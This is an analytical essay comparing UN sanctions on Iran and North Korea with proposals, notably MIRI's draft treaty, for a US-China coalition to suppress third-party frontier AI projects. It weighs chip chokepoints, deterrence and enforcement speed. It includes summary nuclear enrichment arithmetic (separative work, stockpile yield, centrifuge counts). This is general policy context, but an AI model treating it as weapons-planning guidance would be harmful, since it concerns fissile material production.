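# Where Iran and North Korea Sanctions Fail as Analogies for Suppressing Third-Party AI Projects

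## The proposal to treat AI projects like the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs

In 2006 the United Nations Security Council began to impose sanctions on Iran and North Korea over their nuclear programs. Governments banned the sale of centrifuge and missile parts, froze bank accounts, searched ships and eventually cut off most of North Korea's foreign trade. Some people who fear the consequences of advanced artificial intelligence see these measures as a model. They propose that the United States and China agree to limit their own most powerful AI and then jointly stop everyone else from building it. This would be a condominium, meaning joint control by two or more great powers over what others may do. It would target third-party AI projects, which are efforts by states or firms outside the agreement to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Suppression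 here means stopping or holding back such a project by denying it inputs, or by sanctions, sabotage or force.

One detailed version of this proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence (ASI), AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty to halt ASI development. A companion post, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*, addresses the objection that countries outside the treaty could continue developing ASI.

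The MIRI team calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how the world can deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology against its norms. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 pact under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, then built weapons and met crippling sanctions. Iran stayed in the treaty but, according to MIRI, pursued a weapon anyway, and its opponents repeatedly sabotaged the program. (Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.) The team qualifies the comparison, calling the situation with AI "analogous in many ways and different in others", but does not specify the similarities and differences.

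North Korea faced economic punishment that continued after it had its weapon, while Iran faced physical interference with a program that had not yet produced one. MIRI's case relies more on controlling computer chips than on these examples, and a reader could reject them and still accept the argument about chips. But the draft also has to deal with states that get chips anyway, and the post offers Iran and North Korea as the precedents for doing so.

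### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full draft agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A halt therefore has to cover every country, and the United States and China, as the leaders in AI, would have to head the coalition that enforces it.

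An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, carry out inspections and update the technical limits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and reports on civilian nuclear programs. MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles describes what members would accept at home. Small training runs would remain unrestricted, larger ones would need approval and on-site monitoring, and the largest would be illegal. Members would move their AI chips into monitored facilities if they were part of any cluster bigger than a well-funded university laboratory owns. The Technical Body would monitor the factories that make the chips (fabs) and would have to approve sales. Some research would also be controlled, including work that greatly reduces the computation needed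 for training, because a cap on the size of training runs stops working once a small run can do what a large one did before.

Under the draft, a country that joins could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of their monitoring costs paid by richer ones. A country that stays out would get no advanced chips or machines for making them. Members would block imports of its AI services and could add trade restrictions and visa bans. They would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, equip or provide training for banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to do such work would risk arrest.

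If a state or company still made credible progress toward superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, it could destroy the project. Article XII allows force only in an emergency or after alternatives have failed. The attacker must publicly explain its reasons, limit harm to others and stop when the forbidden activity stops.

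Members' obligations are weaker than this ladder suggests. Under Article I, they need only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban against non-members, so China could meet its obligations by standing aside while the United States acted, or vice versa. The Executive Council also decides by consensus, so either power could block a collective decision, as a permanent member can in the Security Council.

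Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Who the third parties would be

The actors outside the agreement would include some quite unlike Iran, the kind of country that the term "non-party state" brings to mind. They would not all respond to the same pressure.

A wealthy state could run a national program by buying chips, building data centers and hiring foreign researchers. The United Arab Emirates has begun to do this. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released its first Falcon language model in 2023. This type of project is the closest to the nuclear cases, because other countries can bargain with the government or punish it. But the likely candidates are much less isolated. MIRI observes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, and counts this as leverage. North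 Korea's opponents had much less leverage of this kind.

A private laboratory in a middle power is harder to suppress. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, answers to investors and customers, and French politicians have treated it as a national champion. To suppress Mistral, the coalition would have to pressure France, an American ally with nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto. MIRI expects such firms to lobby against joining, since they would profit from success while others bore most of the damage from a catastrophe.

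Other groups build on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a model) for anyone to download. Most of the leading Chinese developers do this. A start-up, a university team or a criminal gang can train such a model further with far fewer chips than its creator needed. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that users can modify these models without the developer's knowledge or control. Such a group may have no large data center for a satellite to photograph, and its host government may not know that it exists.

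### What a bomb takes and what a frontier model takes

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the useful isotope. To raise that share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it through long chains of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each separate a little more of the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier atoms. Power reactors commonly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapon designers prefer about 90 percent. Most of the work comes at the start, so a state that has reached 20 percent has done roughly nine-tenths of what weapons-grade material requires. This is why governments worry about stockpiles enriched well below weapons grade.

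The plutonium route uses a reactor, where uranium fuel absorbs neutrons and some of it turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. North Korea took this route first, at its Yongbyon complex, and added enrichment later. Iran concentrated on enriching uranium with centrifuges, at Natanz and Fordow. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The builders must then shape the material into a core, surround it with explosives that compress it evenly, and make the device small and tough enough for a missile. Those steps take skill, but they cannot produce a nuclear weapon without the fissile material.

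Developers train a frontier model on data, mostly text, which software splits into short pieces called tokens. They start with a neural network whose billions of weights are more or less random. The network predicts the next token, and a program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This cycle repeats across trillions of tokens. In post-training, the model then learns from worked examples and from rewards for solving problems. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

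The scarce input is compute, the computing power that specialized chips supply. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and for a network that uses all its weights on every token a common rule of thumb is

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 36 times the level above which MIRI's draft would ban training. This would take 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about two months, running at about 40 percent of their rated speed. The developer also needs about as much electricity as a town uses, a fast network between the chips, and engineers who can keep the run from failing.

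However, compute is only one of the two drivers of AI progress that Scher and colleagues name. The other is better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Physics fixes the amount of uranium-235 in a bomb of a given design fairly tightly, but the number of operations (FLOP) needed to train a model of given ability is not fixed in any comparable way and has been falling for years.

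### The two UN sanctions regimes

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order trade bans, asset freezes and similar measures that bind every member state. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Council relies on each government to write the measures into national law and enforce them through its ports, banks and police. A Panel of Experts investigates breaches and reports them to the Council. Governments can also impose their own sanctions. American "secondary" sanctions reach furthest, because they threaten to cut foreign banks and traders off from the American market if they deal with the target.

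Such measures can work by denial, which keeps the target from getting a part it needs, or by coercion, which increasingly penalizes the target for continuing until its government decides to stop. The UN Security Council used both against Iran and North Korea, starting with nuclear and missile goods in each case and later broadening the sanctions.

| Date | Target | Security Council measure |
|---|---|---|
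| July 2006 | North Korea | Resolution 1695, after missile launches: no trade in missile-related goods |
| July 2006 | Iran | Resolution 1696: demand to suspend enrichment, with a threat of sanctions |
| October 2006 | North Korea | Resolution 1718, after the first nuclear test: bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
| December 2006 | Iran | Resolution 1737: ban on supplies for enrichment, reprocessing and missiles; first asset freezes |
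| 2007–2008 | Iran | Resolutions 1747 and 1803: ban on Iranian arms exports; travel bans; cargo inspections |
| June 2009 | North Korea | Resolution 1874, after the second test: wider arms embargo; Panel of Experts |
| June 2010 | Iran | Resolution 1929: heavy-weapons embargo; ban on work on nuclear-capable missiles; tighter limits on banking; Panel of Experts |
| July 2015 | Iran | Resolution 2231: endorsement of the nuclear deal and a schedule for lifting sanctions |
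| 2016 | North Korea | Resolutions 2270 and 2321: inspection of all cargo; limits on coal exports |
| August–December 2017 | North Korea | Resolutions 2371, 2375 and 2397: bans on exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles; cap of 500,000 barrels a year on refined oil imports; return of North Korean workers from abroad |
| September 2025 | Iran | Return of the measures of 2006–2010 |

By the end of 2017, UN sanctions on North Korea came close to a general trade embargo, which those on Iran never did. The UN did not ban Iran's oil exports, and the heaviest economic pressure came from American sanctions on banks and oil buyers and from a European oil embargo in 2012.

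That pressure preceded the July 2015 deal between Iran and Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and accept closer inspection. In return, the UN lifted its sanctions in January 2016. Under an unusual provision called the snapback, any participating state could complain to the Security Council of serious non-compliance, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto can normally block sanctions, but here it could only help restore them, by defeating the vote to keep them lifted.

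The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and from 2019 Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on August 28, 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The UN measures returned a month later, though China and Russia reject the snapback as invalid. In March 2024, a Russian veto ended the mandate of the Panel of Experts on North Korea, but the sanctions on North Korea remain in force.

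China and Russia voted for every resolution in the table, which is the strongest point in the analogy's favor. For more than a decade, rival great powers agreed on which technology two smaller states must not have and made that agreement binding law.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

Nothing so specific exists for AI. The United States and China held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to that point. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

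The subject came up again after President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep nonstate actors from getting hold of AI models. This resembles nonproliferation language and is probably the closest thing to a basis for joint action against third parties. When China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the outcome on May 19, it mentioned only an "intergovernmental dialogue". Even as Bessent described it, the protocol would be aimed at hackers and criminal groups and would not affect a foreign government's national program.

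Analysts disagreed about how much to ask of the talks. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thought the governments might draw red lines around several dangers, including use by third parties. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report both views, argue only for regular meetings where technical experts share their methods of testing and risk reduction, without bargaining or binding commitments. What followed looks more like their proposal.

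During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither announcement commits either country to restrain anyone else's project. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that both governments also said on the same occasion that Iran should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. They named no third party in their statements on AI.

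The next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, did not change this. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Trump spoke against global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Bessent afterwards reported one point of substance, a rule for the two countries' own armed forces that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

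The United States and China are still early in the sequence MIRI proposes for reaching a treaty. The two powers first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips and research at home. They then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Next they negotiate verifiable limits, and only after that do they put pressure on holdouts. The incident channel is part of the second step, but the two powers have not yet made the promise that should have come first. Meanwhile, Washington uses the coalition's main instrument, control over advanced chips, against Beijing. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed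 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

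## What the sanctions achieved and what AI suppression would need to achieve

Suppose the United States and China reached the last step of MIRI's sequence and began to put pressure on holdouts. Iran and North Korea would be a good guide to what they should do only if six things were true:

1. The nuclear sanctions worked well enough to be worth copying.
2. The coalition can withhold the inputs that a frontier AI project needs.
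3. It can see a violation in time to act.
4. Its members will bear the cost of enforcing the ban and of obeying it themselves.
5. They will stay united, even when the offender is a friend of one of them.
6. If everything else fails, force can finish the job.

A coalition could succeed even if some of these were weaker than others. It would seldom need force if it kept every large stock of chips out of other hands, and slow sanctions might be enough if it could detect a forbidden project years in advance. But there is little reason to cite Iran and North Korea unless the nuclear sanctions worked well enough, and whether they did depends on what AI suppression would require as well as on what happened in the nuclear cases.

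*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, argues that an analogy can teach through its differences. Some critics would reject the comparison outright because AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, and software is hard to detect. But if a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to know that. Nuclear history also supplies concepts, such as deterrence, and makes radical ideas easier to discuss. After the Second World War, for example, governments seriously considered the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body.

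The works Hatz reviews cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so her review is better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of how often it misleads them. Several of those scholars warn that nobody can rerun history to see what another policy would have done. MIRI, however, uses Iran and North Korea as a precedent for dealing with holdouts, which is the most demanding use of the analogy. According to Hatz, transferring a policy directly requires a close similarity that looser uses do not.

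### Scoring the two cases

In testimony on openparliament.ca, Thomas Biersteker, a political scientist who studies UN sanctions, told Canadian legislators that he and his colleagues assess three effects separately: whether sanctions coerced Iran into changing its position, constrained it by raising its costs, and sent it a clear signal with some stigma attached. Assessing the effects of AI suppression separately also helps, though the useful outcomes are slightly different.

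| Outcome | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing: the target never gets the weapon | Failed in 2006 | Holding in 2026, but sanctions are only one possible cause |
| Delaying: the target gets it later | No clear effect; the longest pause came from a bargain | More than three years of firm limits, after a decade of growth |
| Punishing: the target pays a price | Severe | Severe |
| Deterring others: other states decide not to start | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence |

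Sanctions failed more plainly against North Korea than against Iran. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) traces the country's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, while the Security Council kept tightening its sanctions. The first test yielded less than a kiloton, and the last well over 100. The UN imposed its first nuclear sanctions only after the first test, so those sanctions could not have prevented it. The United States had sought UN measures in 1993 and 1994, but China obstructed them.

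Estimates of North Korea's present arsenal vary widely. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, put it at around 60 assembled warheads, with material for at least 30 more, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). South Korea's defense minister gave a range of 80 to 120 in August, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026), shortly after President Trump said 57.

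The longest pause in North Korea's nuclear program lasted eight years and came from a bargain. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil, help in acquiring two power reactors and the prospect of normal relations with Washington. Threats probably helped, since the United States had seriously considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor that year, but Miller and Narang conclude that the program was most restrained when Washington offered substantial inducements. Later sanctions brought no comparable pause, and North Korea carried out more than 80 missile tests between 2010 and 2017. It might have moved even faster without sanctions, but there is no good way to measure that.

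The sanctions caused hardship in North Korea but did not change its policy. Its leaders let the population bear that hardship while they spent heavily on weapons, and the country had relatively little foreign trade to lose.

Iran's record is more mixed. Its nuclear program expanded from 164 centrifuges in 2003 to 19,000 in 2013 as sanctions increased, according to The Japan Times' *Sanctions alone didn't curb Iran's nuclear ambitions* (2016). Iran then accepted the limits of the 2015 deal. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Back to Basics*, written after the strikes of June 2025, credits a decade of mounting pressure for that decision. The Stimson Center's *An Acute Power Imbalance Helped Doom the Iran Nuclear Deal* includes an estimate that sanctions had cost Iran more than $100 billion.

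The sanctions seem to have worked more through Iranian politics than through shortages of parts. Oil and banking sanctions damaged the economy, and in 2013 voters elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to ease the country's isolation. The other side also compromised. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, but the deal let it continue at a low level.

The limits held for more than three years after they took effect in January 2016, including a year after the United States withdrew from the deal. According to the IAEA account quoted in Ford (2025), Iran dropped its commitments step by step from May 2019 and abandoned them altogether on February 23, 2021. By then its uranium stockpile was more than fourteen times the permitted size, according to Crisis Group. Sanctions had therefore succeeded, but that success began to unravel when the United States, which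 had pushed hardest for them, reimposed its own.

Iran is still not among the nine nuclear-armed states that SIPRI counts. It is unclear how much sanctions contributed to this, because sabotage and air strikes also set the program back, and Iran's leaders may never have made the final decision to build a weapon. There is also little verified restraint today. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it declared but has never let them see.

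Results this poor are common. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of researchers cited by The Japan Times, examined 22 UN sanctions regimes up to 2013, divided into 62 episodes. The group judged the sanctions effective in only 22 percent of cases, even though it counted them as effective if they changed the target's behavior, restricted its access to goods and money, or stigmatized it.

### The states that never started

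The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such counts miss most of what sanctions achieve, because governments consider the risk of sanctions before they begin a nuclear weapons program. Those with a lot to lose don't start one. Those that go ahead are mostly inward-looking regimes that have already decided they can withstand sanctions, so sanctions imposed on them fail. This is a selection effect, since the observable cases are the ones in which the threat of sanctions had already failed.

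A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose twenty governments consider building nuclear weapons and the threat of sanctions deters seventeen. The other three build them anyway and are sanctioned. Someone who looks only at the sanctioned countries sees three failures out of three, although the threat worked on seventeen of the twenty.

Miller argues that states are vulnerable to sanctions when they depend on the United States for trade and security. The threat of sanctions became credible only in the late 1970s, after Congress had passed laws requiring penalties and Washington had begun to apply them regularly. Miller supports this account with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Both worked toward a bomb while relying on American protection, and Bell (2023) lists them among the allies that Washington coerced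 or persuaded into stopping. The account also fits the broader trend, in which nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since. In *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from his time there, Miller attributes this decline to American policy.

Reviewers of Miller's work in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, objected that in the same decades the main suppliers of nuclear technology had tightened their export rules and the Soviet Union had cooperated in restraining its own partners. Both changes would also have reduced the number of new programs. The statistics can show that states dependent on the United States held back more than others, but it is harder to separate the effect of fearing sanctions from the other effects of that dependence.

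Even if Miller is right, his evidence does not show that the UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea deterred anyone, because his data stop in 2000 and those sanctions began in 2006. He describes an American threat against countries that depended on the United States. South Korea and Taiwan would be a stronger precedent for MIRI's proposal than the two countries it names.

### Whether an AI ban could deter in the same way

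The best argument for expecting AI sanctions to work better than sanctions on nuclear programs is that many of the likely third-party AI projects would be in countries that depend on the great powers. The United Arab Emirates, for example, depends on them for protection as well as chips. These governments have far more to lose than North Korea's did, and some might never start a project.

Deterrence requires more than dependence. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller sets out three conditions: the state must believe that sanctions will follow, the harm they cause must outweigh the weapon's value to the state, and the state must believe that it can escape them by holding back.

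An AI ban would begin with no record of enforcement. The threat of sanctions over nuclear programs took decades to become believable, and Washington built its reputation by punishing offenders. Until the AI coalition had punished a violator, each government would have to guess whether Washington and Beijing would enforce the ban, and the first government to test them might be an important trading partner.

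The promise to leave compliant states alone has also lost credibility. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed until the United States overthrew its government in 2003. Libya gave up its programs that same year, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that brought down Muammar Qaddafi. The United States was slow to deliver what it had promised North Korea in 1994, and it later left the Iran deal while Iran was still complying. Miller concludes that this pattern has weakened sanctions, because a government that expects punishment either way has little reason to comply. He recommends faster sanctions relief, closer consultation with Congress so that the next president does not undo a deal, and sometimes prioritizing nonproliferation over other disputes.

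An AI coalition would find the last of these difficult. The United States already restricts chip exports to stay ahead of China, and a third country could reasonably suspect that it would keep doing so for commercial or military reasons even if that country complied fully. MIRI's draft offers members access to the coalition's computing clusters, but a country that relied on them would have to trust two governments not to switch them off over an unrelated dispute.

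Deterrence also weakens if success would put a government beyond punishment. A government developing nuclear weapons is exposed to sanctions for years, and North Korea remained under them even after it had built a bomb. A government that expected superintelligence to give it an overwhelming advantage might care little about a trade embargo planned for afterwards. MIRI warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can get there before others can stop it. Penalties would have to come early in a project, while the government still feared them.

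Some actors, such as a criminal gang that modifies an open-weight model, also have no export trade to weigh against the gains.

If Miller's effect did carry over to AI, it would reduce the number of projects without making the remaining ones easier to stop. They would tend to be the most isolated or the best hidden. Isolation might leave them short of chips, which would help the coalition, but if a single success would be a catastrophe, the coalition would still have to stop every project.

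### How much failure the world could survive

Sanctions failed to stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb, but the world could live with that failure. North Korea's neighbors and the United States adapted, chiefly by threatening retaliation if it ever used the weapon, and the sanctions stayed in place to limit what it could buy and sell. In MIRI's view, the world would have no chance to adapt after a failure with superintelligence, because a single reckless project anywhere could "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states" and end in human extinction.

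That standard is much harder to meet than it may sound, because small chances add up. If each project has the same independent chance *p* of slipping through in a given year, then over *n* projects and *t* years

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t).

The figures below are illustrative. Nobody knows the real probabilities.

| Yearly chance that a given project slips through | Ten projects over five years | Three projects over five years |
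|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 54% |
| 1% | 39% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.5% |

If ten projects each had a 5 percent yearly chance of success, the coalition would probably fail within five years. Cutting each project's yearly chance to 1 percent would leave a 39 percent risk over the same period, and getting that risk down to about 5 percent would require a yearly chance of one in a thousand. The right-hand column shows what deterrence could add by persuading seven of the ten never to start. At a yearly chance of 1 percent, the five-year risk would fall from 39 to 14 percent, which is a large improvement but still a frightening risk of extinction.

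Real projects would not be independent. If they all depended on the same smuggling route or published discovery, for example, they would tend to succeed or fail together. For a given average chance of success, this makes it less likely that at least one succeeds but more likely that several do. Each project's chance would also change over time. If its annual chance began at 1 percent and doubled every year as training became cheaper, ten independent projects would have about a 96 percent chance of at least one success within five years.

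The nuclear record falls well short of this standard. By Miller and Narang's count, about thirty states have begun weapons programs and ten have acquired the bomb. Excluding the five great powers that now hold permanent seats on the Security Council, about one program in five succeeded. If ten AI projects each had a one-in-five chance, at least one would succeed about 89 percent of the time. Many of the governments that stopped did so for their own reasons, so even this record may overstate how well efforts to stop them worked.

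*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that nuclear weapons have binary strategic value: a state either has them or does not, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position. It argues that AI's value is continuous, like that of engines or aircraft carriers. A better model is worth more than a worse one, but there is no single threshold at which everything changes. If so, a third-party project that arrives late or performs less well would be tolerable, and a regime designed to prevent every success would have the wrong goal.

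The critics allow that superintelligence might be different, because it could give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. The two sides disagree mainly about whether there is a threshold beyond which one project endangers everyone. The critics describe the technology below that threshold fairly well, but MIRI's case depends on the technology above it. Continuous progress would not prove the critics right, since abilities could improve smoothly and still reach a level at which people lost control. Nuclear capability is also less binary than the critics suggest. North Korea's first device was weak, and the growth of its arsenal since then has mattered a great deal to its neighbors.

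The coalition's goal therefore depends on what it fears. If it fears loss of control, it needs to stop or delay every project that could cross the threshold until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which MIRI thinks may take years. Punishing an offender after it has crossed the threshold would achieve nothing.

If the fear is misuse, such as terrorists getting help with a biological weapon, suppression may not have to stop every project. Each additional group with a dangerous model raises the risk, and each year of delay gives governments time to improve vaccines, screening and computer security, so a coalition that stopped nine projects out of ten would still help. But it might have to worry about models well below the frontier, and therefore about far more people. The AI Frontiers critics doubt how real this danger is, and note that a larger supply of physics PhDs also makes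 such weapons easier to acquire, yet nobody regulates doctorates as arms.

A military lead is relative, so a rival who stays two years behind is no great threat while the leaders keep moving. Sanctions that only slow rivals down can preserve such a lead, and the nuclear record offers the most encouragement for this use of them. But MIRI's agreement would have both leaders, the United States and China, stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that the closest developer in any other country would then need only a couple of years to catch up, so slowing that developer down would only postpone the moment when it overtakes them.

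### Slow sanctions and short leads

Sanctions are slow. The pressure on Iran took eight years to build, from 2005 to 2013, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. For North Korea, more than eleven years passed between the ban on missile-related trade in July 2006 and the near-embargo of December 2017. Scher and colleagues allow only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere would catch up with the United States and China, and a single large training run can take about two months.

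AI would keep advancing during an eight-year campaign. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years. That is about 4.5-fold growth per year, which would multiply the compute by roughly 175,000 over eight years. The paper also expects better algorithms to soon make any fixed limit on training outdated, and recommends giving regulators the power to revise it quickly. MIRI's draft would let its Technical Body change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, unless the Executive Council objected.

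These growth rates come from companies that could buy all the chips they could afford, and a project under sanctions would move more slowly. MIRI expects that a state with little compute would need many years of research before better algorithms offset the coalition's hardware advantage. If that is right, the coalition would have much longer than a couple of years. But this assumes that the chip controls work and that the project starts with little compute, and a wealthy state that had stockpiled chips would not meet the second condition.

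Much of the delay in the nuclear cases was also political. The Security Council had to negotiate each new resolution, often after another test or another failed round of talks. An AI treaty could settle the penalties in advance, as the Iran deal did with its snapback provision, which restored the UN measures thirty days after the European complaint. A coalition could stop chip deliveries at least that fast. Economic hardship takes longer to change a government's mind. In 2025, the Center on Global Energy Policy was still describing the damage from the 2018 American sanctions as cumulative, visible for example in Iran's failing electricity supply. A coalition trying to stop a project that might finish within a year or two would have to rely mainly on denying it chips.

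## Chokepoints: fissile material compared with chips and chip factories

A coalition with only a year or two to stop an AI project would have to withhold something the project needs immediately. The ideal target is a chokepoint, an essential input that few suppliers control. Supporters of an AI agreement hope that advanced chips can serve as one, as uranium and plutonium do for nuclear weapons. But AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something unavailable elsewhere, and argues that AI has no such input.

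A good chokepoint passes four tests:

1. The input is necessary.
2. Few suppliers can provide it.
3. Nothing else can replace it.
4. The amount a project needs stays fixed, so a limit written today still works in ten years.

| Test | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes | Yes, with today's training methods |
| Few suppliers | Only until a state learns to make its own | Yes, for the most advanced chips |
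| No replacement | Nearly: uranium and plutonium can replace each other | Partly: older chips, rented chips and better algorithms all help |
| Fixed amount | Nearly: a few kilograms since 1945 | No: the amount has been falling several-fold a year |

Iran and North Korea eventually stopped depending on foreign suppliers for fissile material, but few AI projects could do the same with chips, so the supply of chips is easier to control. Limits on quantity, however, work much less well for chips than for fissile material, because a project can do more each year with even a modest stock of chips.

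### How Iran and North Korea made their own material

The amount of fissile material in a bomb has changed little since 1945. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Skilled designers can use less, but eight decades of research have not produced a bomb that needs only a few grams.

Governments found it harder to control the supply of fissile material. Uranium ore is common, and Iran and North Korea both mine it, so exporters concentrated on the equipment that turns ore into weapons material. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to sell reactors, enrichment plants and their specialized parts only under IAEA inspection. In 1992, they extended the controls to some goods with ordinary industrial uses, such as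 high-strength metals and precision machine tools.

North Korea got around these controls by choosing a reactor it could build alone. Its engineers followed a 1950s British design whose details Britain had published. The reactor burns natural uranium and uses graphite to slow the neutrons, so it needs neither enriched fuel nor heavy water from abroad. It started up at Yongbyon in 1986.

Both countries turned to Abdul Qadeer Khan for help enriching uranium. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. His network began selling Iran drawings and sample parts in 1987. According to Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf, Khan also sent North Korea about two dozen centrifuges. Engineers in both countries then learned to build more. In 2010, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a new hall that its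 engineers said held 2,000 centrifuges.

The controls did slow Iran. Nineteen years passed between its first purchases from Khan and April 2006, when it announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade. Its early centrifuges often broke. But by the time the Security Council banned enrichment supplies that December, Iran could make most of a centrifuge itself. The ban could only interrupt the remaining imports, such as special steel and carbon fiber.

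Iran went on to build up a stockpile that no supplier could take back. By the IAEA's estimate, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent at the time of the June 2025 air strikes. The uranium-235 in that stockpile weighs

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg,

or a little over ten times the IAEA's 25-kilogram "significant quantity" for one bomb.

Iran has also done nearly all the work of enriching this material to weapons grade. Engineers measure that work in separative work units. Producing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment from natural uranium takes about 6 tonnes of it and about 5,400 units of work. Producing the same amount from 60 percent material takes about 49 kilograms and only some 60 units, about 1 percent as much work. Some uranium-235 stays behind in the waste, so the stockpile would yield about nine times those 25 kilograms. Fewer than 200 modern centrifuges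 could do the work for one bomb in about a month. Inspectors have been unable to confirm where the material is since the bombing, but if Iran can still reach it and has a few hundred working centrifuges, export controls come too late to keep it from making weapons-grade uranium.

### From lithography machine to finished chip

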